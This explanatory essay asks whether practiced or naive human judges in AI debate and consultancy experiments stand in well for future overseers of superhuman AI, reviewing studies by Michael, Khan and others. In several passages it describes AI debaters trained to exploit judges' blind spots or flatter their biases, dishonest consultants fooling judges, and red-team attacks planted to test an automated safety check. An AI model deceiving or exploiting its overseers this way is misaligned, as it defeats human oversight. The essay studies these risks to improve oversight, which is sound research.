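# Practiced or Naive Judges as Stand-ins for Future Overseers of Superhuman AI

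## What does the judge in an oversight experiment stand for?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check unaided. Researchers design procedures to help a person correctly judge the work of a more knowledgeable AI, and they test these procedures on people. In a typical experiment, a participant called the judge decides which of two answers is correct after reading arguments from someone who knows more. The judge stands in for an overseer, the person who will one day supervise a real AI system. Some experiments used people who judged for months and learned after every session whether they had been right, while others recruited strangers online who judged only once.

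Human verdicts matter because developers train AI models on them. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect judges to have this difficulty across a wide range of tasks once AI systems match or exceed people at them.

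In mathematics, AI has already helped produce a proof that has been verified but that mathematicians do not yet understand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He produced it with the company's AI models. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Landymore puts the unreleased prose version at 60,000 pages (*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand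 the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Here a machine did the checking that no reader could have done, though people still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, shows that a line of code can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem and be false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same guide reports that only about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Most questions outside mathematics, such as whether a piece of medical advice is sound, have no such checker.

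### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to test methods for supervising systems that nobody can check. In this approach, which she called sandwiching, researchers choose a task at which the model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a procedure that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. One of her examples is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages first train a model to translate well, which sets the standard. Researchers then try to match that standard using only people who are fluent in one of the languages and have, at most, a dictionary for the other. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay entirely out of the training under test, since any help from them would spoil the comparison.

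Sandwiching works only while some people still outperform the model. In an appendix, Cotra considered what happens once a model outperforms every human at a loosely defined task such as picking stocks, leaving no reference group. She was very unsure, but her starting assumption was that techniques that had worked in sandwiching "stand a good chance of just continuing to work". Every experiment with human judges relies on some version of that assumption.

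Debate is one of the procedures researchers test this way. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates it with the question of where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska side has nothing further to say, so Bali wins, and the judge never had to think of the passport issue unaided. Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

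Consultancy removes the opponent. One informed party argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can only ask questions. In the vacation example, if a single adviser is assigned to defend Bali, the passport comes up only if the judge raises it. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate and describe it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, with an expert who is deliberately dishonest in half the sessions. The even split also keeps the comparison fair, because the judge starts with a 50% chance of being right in both conditions. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that assigned positions can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have endorsed. A gap between debate and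 consultancy may therefore partly reflect this handicap.

All these designs need a checkable task, meaning one whose correct answer the experimenters know. Irving and Askell point out that debate is for questions with no other source of truth, because developers who had such a source would train models on it directly. They add that without one, nobody can tell whether the right side won a debate. Experimenters therefore choose questions to which they know the answer and the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. Most annotators who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, and all those with unlimited time got them right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote a hundred pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological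 developments, and they acknowledge that no domain expert verified them.

Known answers also make practice possible, because experimenters can tell judges after each session whether they chose correctly. Michael and colleagues did this so that judges would correct their mistakes and become as effective as possible with limited data. They add that such feedback may not exist once an AI debate system is in use.

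### Three stand-ins

In each of these studies, a participant stands in for the overseer, a checkable task for the work that future systems will do, and a present-day debater or model for a superhuman system.

| Study | In place of the overseer | In place of future tasks | In place of a superhuman system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and Askell, informal trials | Laypeople | Questions in theoretical computer science | Two human experts, one of them lying |
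| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters, with feedback after each session | Questions about a story the judge cannot read | People who have read the story; in some sessions GPT-4 |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants without expertise in the topic, each judging one case | Choosing between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development | Claude Opus 4.5 |

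The argument over practiced and naive judges is about the overseer's role. But whether a judge is good enough for that role depends on the task and the opponent.

Irving and Askell observe that once developers have settled on a judge, training will produce debaters that either help that judge or exploit the judge's weaknesses. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that when a judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument into the judge's blind spots. Human debaters may never find those spots. Michael and colleagues concede that mistakes by the dishonest side may partly explain their judges' accuracy, and that they have no good way to find out.

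A judge's success can depend on the kind of opponent they face, as a small game shows. Irving and Askell had two people argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see a single pixel from each side at the end. The honest player usually won. But the judge could defeat the purpose of the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details as possible, because the honest player could list them quickly and the liar could not. This slowness is a "tell", a sign that gives away the dishonest party without bearing on whether the answer is true. A judge who knows this trick will look excellent, but there is little reason to think it would work on an AI system, which need not slow down to invent things.

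The task matters in the same way. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier work that had seemed to show simple oversight procedures succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The apparent success therefore reflected not only the judges and the procedure but also the expertise gap, the difference in knowledge or ability between the judge and the party under judgment. Experimenters can also create this gap in ways that only loosely resemble the future case. Michael and colleagues created it by withholding a text from the judges, and they do not know whether their result would hold for a gap in reasoning or persuasion. Carro and colleagues relied on a model that was more capable in general, but their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, and they required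 little multi-step reasoning.

If Irving and Askell are right, the choice of judge could determine whether debate helps or hurts in an experiment. They suggest that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge would end up with fewer biases and something like extra reasoning power, while a weak one would reward debaters for playing to its biases. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition, and say that the threshold could vary widely between questions.

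### What a practiced judge has that a naive one lacks

Someone who has judged fifty debates differs from a beginner in several ways, which don't always occur together. The least interesting difference is that they know the interface and rules better. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges read the transcript beside a panel of quotations, entered a probability for each answer, and chose after every round whether to accept a small penalty to continue. A person can make mistakes with rules like these without being a poor reasoner. Some judges ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

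Skill at weighing arguments is closer to what people usually have in mind. It includes noticing when one side has dodged a point, or asking for the quotation that would settle the matter. According to Irving and Askell, a sufficiently strong judge can follow arguments that the judge could not have come up with, by testing them for consistency with one another and with facts people can check.

Calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right, is a separate ability. A judge can pick the right side most of the time and still be far too sure. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

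S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm punishes misplaced certainty. Suppose a judge is right in nine cases out of ten. Leaving the penalty for length aside, reporting 90% confidence each time earns an average of about −0.47, while reporting 99% earns about −0.68, because the one error in ten costs so much. Repeated scoring with the answers shown can teach a judge to report honest odds. It does not by itself make anyone better at following an argument.

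Practice can also teach judges how the questions were written. Some questions in the story experiment were ambiguous or plainly faulty, so Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They describe knowing how the questions came about as essential to judging in their set-up. But when a user asks an AI system an open question, no question writer has marked an answer as correct, so any ambiguity has to be resolved according to what that user wants to know and why.

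The judges also knew how opponents behave. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so they knew from experience what defending a false answer was like. Without being told to punish lies heavily, they came to share a habit of deciding strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. That habit makes sense only against certain opponents, because a judge has to allow for mistakes if honest debaters sometimes make false statements by accident, as a few did.

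Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject, and it is easy to confuse with practice at judging. Irving and Askell warn that the two may be quite different, and mention evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. Experimenters usually try to keep subject knowledge out. In the story experiment, no judge judged more than one question on the same story, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues instead asked participants about their beliefs beforehand and balanced the groups so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

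### Training people and selecting them

Practiced judges may do well because practice improved them or because they were good to begin with. Irving and Askell treat these as separate research questions and compare judges to forecasters. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and who kept their accuracy for years. If luck had put them at the top, they would have drifted back towards the average, so their lasting accuracy is evidence for selection. The project also found that brief training in probability improved forecasters in general, with effects still visible one to two years later, which is evidence for training. Irving and Askell hope to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way.

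The effects of practice and selection are hard to separate in oversight experiments. Of the 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues, 12 came from the New York University debate team and had at least a year of competitive debating experience, and six more belonged to the research team, so most were unusual before the first session. To isolate the effect of practice, experimenters would have to follow the same judges over time or assign practice at random. To isolate the effect of selection, they would have to pick the best judges on one set of questions and see whether those judges still do better on another. Irving and Askell acknowledge that experimenters need questions with known answers to tell whether a filter picks out good judges, and that any filter may introduce biases of its own.

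Some researchers think future overseers will be trained, experienced professionals, so experiments should use judges who have had time to get good at the task. Others worry that judges who practice on questions with known answers, against people or present-day models, learn skills that would fail against a superhuman system. Experiments with these judges would then make oversight look more reliable than it is.

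## Why would trained, experienced judges resemble future overseers?

The case for practiced judges begins with a prediction about who will do the work. In steps, it runs:

1. Supervising AI systems where mistakes are costly will be somebody's job.
2. Employers will select people for that job, train them, and correct them when they go wrong.
3. A naive judge therefore makes some errors that no working overseer would make.
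4. An experiment with naive judges therefore understates how well oversight can work.

The argument depends heavily on the word "some" in its third step. A morning's training would fix a naive judge's misreading of the scoring rule, but an overseer with ten years in the job might still believe the same fluent lie that a naive judge believes. The argument gives researchers a reason to discount errors like the misread rule, but it doesn't show how many of a beginner's errors are of that kind. It also gives them no reason to trust a practiced judge's successes, since a person can improve a great deal and still fall short of what the job needs.

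Some errors also have an easier fix than practice. To keep judges from ending a debate too early, Michael and colleagues suggest a compulsory extra round. That rule would protect beginners as well as veterans, so researchers could remove such errors without recruiting judges for months.

### Is oversight a job?

People already supervise AI in many roles. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe how people use their judgment at every stage of aligning a model, when they choose its training data, state preferences between its outputs, audit it, and monitor it during tasks.

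Several of these roles are clearly jobs. Companies pay raters to compare a model's outputs and hire specialists such as doctors and programmers to grade answers in their fields. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. If the two figures grow together, each person would handle about a thousand interactions, far more than a naive judge sees. They also thought developers might need to track who was judging well and give those people's judgments more weight or give them a supervisory role.

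But a thousand judgments need not bring a thousand corrections, since some of the questions will have no known answer.

Outside testers are in a better position because they can plant the errors themselves. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones an automated check at Anthropic would miss. Apollo could score every result because it knew which actions were attacks. Anthropic's staff then strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. This is professional oversight with feedback, although the professionals were looking for a system's weaknesses, not deciding which of two answers was true.

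Ordinary users also supervise AI when they approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, and other AI models increasingly check those actions in the users' place. Neither group fits the first step of the argument well.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The closest thing to a legal job description for overseers is Article 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It requires organizations that deploy "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or whom to give credit, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

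Article 14 requires that the system enable these people to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

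These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The law also softened a more general duty, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. It did not change the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

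For these systems, the law supports the first step of the argument and part of the second. It gives much less support for expecting the overseer to resemble a practiced judge, because neither article requires anyone to measure how often an overseer catches wrong outputs or to show overseers the right answers afterward.

Future overseers may also receive a different kind of training from judges in experiments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, gives an example from recruitment with several overseers. A hiring manager decides whether the AI's evaluation of each applicant is adequate to use, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers assess complaints about fairness. The hiring manager is trained both to assess applicants and to use the AI as an aid, and so is a domain expert who could assess an applicant without the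 system. Judges in oversight experiments usually lack such knowledge. It isn't obvious that someone who has judged fifty debates about unfamiliar stories can stand in for someone who has hired fifty people, even though both are experienced.

Regulators can also check whether overseers were trained more easily than they can check whether the training worked. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on legal penalties for failures of AI oversight, calls procedure a poor proxy for effective oversight: an outsider can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch a mistake. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Their professional training therefore did not fully protect them from the AI's mistakes,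 though this figure alone doesn't show how often they were wrong or whether the AI helped them overall.

Actual workplaces may not even train their overseers. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organizational chart and assume it meets the requirement. Some oversight may also be too much for one person, however well qualified. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) considers court judges who use AI to support their decisions. Few people have more professional practice at weighing arguments, yet Banks finds that overseeing these systems is too big a task for judges alone.

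### Selecting and training better judges

For the second step of the argument, Irving and Askell reason from what developers could do, rather than what employers do today. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, so it is a problem for them if a laboratory changes that behavior. Developers who need good verdicts are more like engineers. They can train judges who need it and stop using verdicts from those who still judge badly, provided that this filter doesn't introduce too much bias. On this view, developers could end up with judges who are more accurate than people picked at random.

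Irving and Askell argue that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Their threshold model follows from this idea and helps explain how much training judges could change the outcome. If a judge will drop a false belief when someone exposes the error, an honest debater can win by exposing it, so training the debaters rewards honesty. If the judge refuses to drop the belief, the debater who flatters it wins, and training produces more flattery. The two judges may differ only slightly in temperament but would produce very different debaters.

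If debate has such a threshold, a failed experiment with naive judges might mean only that they were below it without training. A little practice could then greatly help someone just below the threshold and do nothing for someone far below it. But a success with practiced judges would apply only to people above the threshold, so developers could not extend it to raters who had never had the same training.

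Irving and Askell doubt the threshold model. The region between failure and success could be very wide, in which case more skill would bring gradual improvement rather than a sudden change. The threshold could also vary between questions. A judge might clear it for questions about a short story but miss it for questions about computer code, and more practice with stories wouldn't reveal the problem. Irving and Askell also say it is unclear whether people in general are above or below the threshold.

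Voting has a threshold that is easier to calculate, at 50% accuracy per judge. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions, when they ask whether teams would judge better than individuals. If eleven judges vote, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. A capable debater can also make voting less useful by exploiting a bias that all eleven share, because they then go wrong together and the extra votes add very little.

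Irving and Askell hope for "superjudges", and teams are one way to get them. Researchers could find promising individuals by comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. To train these individuals, Irving and Askell suggest practice, peer review, tournaments, and formal methods such as argument mapping, in which people diagram how the parts of an argument support one another.

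They would call someone a superjudge only if developers had high confidence that the best possible debaters, arguing before that person, would end up behaving as people want. A good record against today's debaters would not be enough. In 2019 this was a proposal for research, and they did not expect measuring judges' ability to be easy.

They also mention the more modest goal of training judges to recognize questions they cannot judge. Developers could then stop AI systems from pretending to answer those questions. An overseer who reliably declines to rule on confusing cases may be safer than one who is right slightly more often but never declines. An experiment that forces every judge to choose an answer would not measure this skill.

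### Why correct the judges at all?

Michael and colleagues had a more technical reason for showing their judges the right answers. They wanted to get as close as they could to the Nash equilibrium between humans in debate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

Experience matters because developers would train AI debaters against a judge over very many rounds. They need to know where play will settle, which happens only when neither the judge nor the debaters can gain from another change. The first round can be a bad guide to that. Suppose that new judges tend to believe whichever debater quotes the story more. A dishonest debater can then win by piling up irrelevant quotations. After a few sessions, the judges see that they are losing points and start to ask whether the quotations bear on the question.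 Padding stops working, so the debater tries something else. A researcher who stopped after one session would have measured how well judges resist padding, even though debaters would soon abandon it.

By this reasoning, feedback is a shortcut that helps judges adjust faster. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could adjust too, since they also saw the right answer at the end and the judge's stated probabilities throughout. This matters because if only the judges had improved, their higher accuracy would not be evidence about equilibrium.

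Even so, they may have moved closer to an equilibrium without reaching it, and the equilibrium they were aiming for was between people. Play with AI debaters might settle into a different equilibrium, where the habits that helped a judge against students might be useless.

Michael and colleagues concede that deployed systems may lack feedback. This weakens the equilibrium argument more than it may seem to, because only the judge would lose feedback. A judge needs the true answer to learn that a verdict was wrong, while debaters are trained to win and so need only the verdict. Without known answers, the debaters can keep adapting to the judge, but the judge has little basis for adapting to them. The argument therefore best supports practiced judges where overseers will keep getting some questions with known answers among their real work.

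### Hurried users and automated judges

Much oversight may never be done by professionals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its users for permission before running commands, and Anthropic found that they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks without knowing which behavior was under study. Partway through each session, it replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

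The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. They were repeating the task without correction, since nearly every request was harmless and approving one had no bad consequences they could learn from. They were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Still, the result counts against treating experience as good in itself. Routine approvals seem to teach people to stop looking, even if judging fifty debates with the answers shown may teach them to look harder.

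Longer experience seems to have a similar effect. New users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may be reasonable if they have learned when to trust it, and the product has also improved. But they are not becoming more like the judges in the story experiment, who had unlimited time to think, were paid by the hour, and competed for a place on a leaderboard. Such judges are poor stand-ins for a user with dozens of requests to get through.

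How much people hurry depends partly on what they have to decide, though. Users rejected only 3% of requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than errors, but the same population looks far less passive when the decisions are fewer and larger.

Anthropic responded by letting AI make the routine checks, and in August 2026 it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. So the first step of the argument holds in a narrower form. As AI takes over routine decisions, those left to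 people are likely to be rarer and more serious, and an organization has more reason to give them to someone with training.

Training could also help least with these remaining decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents doing alignment research and argues that, on vague tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate that the work is correct. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error, with possibly catastrophic results. An overseer in that position cannot learn the job by making mistakes and hearing about them afterward. The second step of the argument assumed that employers could correct their overseers, but here the correction might come too late to help.

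AI judges would still need practiced people to teach them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue for combining human and AI judgment, since people find it increasingly hard to verify AI outputs and give good feedback on their own. Michael and colleagues propose recruiting skilled people who are not domain experts, giving them calibration training and continuous feedback, and having them judge debates on a wide variety of questions. Developers would use the results to train an AI judge, and then train debaters against it. People would keep judging debates in new subjects as the debaters improved, so that the AI judge didn't fall behind.

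In this plan, a fairly small group of people would shape the verdicts in far more debates than they could read. A developer would have good reason to choose them carefully and train them well, so a practiced judge is a reasonable stand-in for one of them. If they shared a bad habit, the AI judge could learn it from their verdicts and repeat it across those debates, and the debaters would then have an incentive to exploit it.

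Ideally, judges should know very little about the topic of a debate, but as Michael and colleagues point out, they become more familiar with a topic the longer they work on it. Developers would therefore have to keep finding topics that are new to their most experienced judges.

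## What have experiments with practiced judges found?

Most of the evidence on practiced judges comes from two experiments that ran between February 2023 and January 2024. In both, people judged debates about ten percentage points more accurately than consultancies. But neither experiment included unpracticed judges, so the main figures don't show how much practice helped. Details such as the order in which judges used the two protocols and the mistakes they kept making offer better clues. The debaters were people or AI models of the GPT-4 generation, which today's models far surpass, so these results are historical.

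### Debaters who judged one another

After pilots in the autumn of 2022, Michael and colleagues collected their data from February to August 2023. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and an average debate between people revealed only 3.5% of it. The 413 sessions fell into four conditions:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
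| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With people, the gap between debate and consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise only about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who had read the story would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Judges of human debates scored 8.5 points below that ceiling.

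The judges did less well by score than by accuracy. A judge who reported 50% for each answer and stopped at once would have scored −1, and the average judge beat that only in debates between people. In consultancy with a person, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. The real judges averaged −1.24. The penalty explains roughly half of the difference, and misplaced confidence explains the rest.

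Judges were most clearly overconfident at the top of the scale. In every condition, those who reported 90% to 100% confidence were right less often than they expected. In debates between people, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges of these debates were underconfident, while judges of human consultants were still overconfident. Judges made these errors despite the feedback, and although they could see, before committing themselves, what they would score if each answer was right. They may have been even more overconfident when they started.

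Some judges did far better than others. The two best judged all 36 of their human debates correctly, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck probably accounts for part of this. The 154 debates come to about eight per participant, and a judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get eight in a row right about a quarter of the time. The spread in skill is smaller in a statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to their data. The estimated accuracy in human debates is about 86% for an average judge, about 90% for a judge one standard deviation better, and about 79% for a judge one standard deviation worse.

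The two best judges averaged about 18 human debates each, more than twice the overall average. This is consistent with practice helping, but people who were good at judging may simply have done more of it.

Michael and colleagues then read through every wrong verdict and noted what had contributed to it, often more than one thing. In 38% of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's, in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, and 17% involved a misread question. These judges had judged about 22 sessions each on average across all conditions, but they still made some mistakes that look like a beginner's. Some of the blame lay with the honest debaters, who had failed to use important evidence in 46% of these cases.

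Judges made a different mistake in consultancies. In 52% of their wrong verdicts, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. To get that evidence, the judge has to guess which passage is missing and ask for it. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

### Months of debates before the first consultancy

Participants in Michael and colleagues' study had months of experience with debate before they judged their first consultancy. This weakness in the comparison between the two matters a lot for the question of practice. Debates began in February, but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July.

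The effect of this order depends on what the judges had learned. Some skills, such as using the scoring rule or reading a story from fragments, would help in either protocol. Judges would have brought these skills to every consultancy, while some debates took place in the months when they were still learning. That would favor consultancy, so the ten-point gap would understate debate's advantage. But if the judges had mostly learned how to judge debates, they came to consultancy as beginners, and the gap exaggerates debate's advantage.

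The participants' own experience favors the second possibility. Michael and colleagues held group meetings to go over sessions that had gone wrong. When these meetings became regular, participants were already quite experienced with human debates but were still learning consultancy. A debate judge hardly needs the tactics they worked out, because an opponent already challenges the other side's claims. One tactic was to put together the best story for the opposing answer and ask the consultant to disprove it. Another was to ask for quotations from parts of the text the consultant had avoided, even picking them at random.

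The judges' uneven practice probably inflated debate's lead, but the consultants were new to their role too. A dishonest consultant with more practice might have fooled judges more often, and participants were working out how to do that. One of their tips was that if a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, the consultant should say the story contained none.

Michael and colleagues checked for a related problem, that the group of participants changed over the months. Their model gives each judge a separate skill level, and the gap between human debate and human consultancy was still barely significant (p = 0.0487). This accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to take part in more debates, but not that the same judges got better over time, because the model has no term for the date or for how many sessions a judge had already done.

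The sessions with GPT-4 suggest that practice could also teach very specific skills. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, acting as a consultant, defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Participants had noticed that a model arguing for a wrong answer might give away the truth if the judge asked it to summarize the whole story. Judges' skill varied far more in this condition than in any other, perhaps because only some of them used such tricks well. Estimated accuracy was barely better than a coin flip for a judge one standard deviation below average and about 97% for a judge one standard deviation above.

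### Crowdworkers with a week of training

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection but had AI models do all the arguing. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. Pareto had already vetted them for fluent English and strong general reasoning. The workers then went through five stages:

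1. For a week, each judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one.
2. For another week, each judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues then dropped nine people.
3. The remaining 21 played a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus for an hour or two.
4. Over five weeks, they made 2,362 judgments in seven batches, while Khan and colleagues tried out different models and prompts.
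5. In a final test that lasted four weeks, they made 953 judgments on 47 new questions.

Khan and colleagues trained people on easy questions and tested them on hard ones because they wanted methods that would still work where nobody knows the answers. Unlike the student debaters, who learned the correct answer after every session, their judges never learned the answer to a hard question. A typical judge learned the correct answers to 24 questions, then made more than a hundred further judgments without learning the answers before the final test began.

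In that test, judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" baseline, though these people lacked a transcript, not necessarily practice. Debate's advantage was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). Judges of debates were no more accurate when they could ask questions, which is surprising because experienced judges might be expected to gain the most from that chance.

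These judges also learned debate and consultancy more or less together from their first week of training, although one batch contained only debates. The earlier experiment's order problem therefore hardly applies here. The gap was again about ten points, so it seems unlikely that order alone produced the earlier gap.

### Why training can't take all the credit

Khan and colleagues changed the group as well as training it, so the 88% can't be attributed to the week's training alone. They removed workers in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others, and workers whose written explanations they rated as low quality. They chose not to select on accuracy because that would have required the answers to hard questions. They later found that ranking workers by accuracy gave very similar results, so the workers they removed were mostly the less accurate ones.

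Suppose that, after training, 21 workers had a true accuracy of 88% and the other nine had 75%. The group would average about 84%, and dropping the nine would raise that average by four points even if nobody had improved. The real size of this effect is unknown because Khan and colleagues did not test people before the first week or leave some of them untrained.

If most people share a bias, selecting judges for agreement will keep those people and may remove the few who don't share it.

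Further practice seems to have helped little. In debates where judges read a finished transcript, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across the seven batches before the final test, and was 88% in the test itself. Accuracy therefore rose by about two points at most between the first batch and the final test, despite the extra judgments. Judges may have learned most of what they could in the first two weeks, or practice without answers may teach very little. The batches also differed in their questions, prompts and models, so harder debates could have hidden some improvement.

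Training may not deserve all the credit for these judges' calibration either. Unlike the student debaters, they tended to be underconfident in debates. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts with less than 75% confidence from the debates without judge questions, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. The calibration game may have helped, but the interface also capped confidence at 95%, so these judges could not make the most extreme mistakes that the student debaters could.

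In an earlier attempt to teach calibration, workers saw a score during training that rewarded honest probabilities, much like the one the student debaters had. Many workers nevertheless concluded that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible on every question. Khan and colleagues removed the score and instead explained what they wanted.

Khan and colleagues knew that the student debaters had tended to stop too early when judging, so they fixed the length at three rounds, which dealt with the mistake more reliably than practice had. Inattention was harder to remove, and contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates. The most common problem by far was the honest model's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67%. Even a practiced judge depends on someone to bring up the right evidence, and when weaker models debated, accuracy was lower than in any of the GPT-4 batches.

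Pooling the judges' verdicts helped more than anything they seem to have learned during the experiments. When Khan and colleagues combined several verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different transcript, so pooling may have offset the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

### Non-programmers judging code

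Withholding a story creates only one kind of expertise gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt by New York University researchers to create another, in which judges would not understand the subject even when they could see all the material. The researchers showed people with no programming experience a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to decide which output the code would produce, with help from either two debating models or a single consultant, and could also use a search engine.

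All five judges had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they were practiced at judging, but they were new to the subject. The postmortem doesn't report how many sessions each had judged before, or whether they learned the answers to the coding questions afterward.

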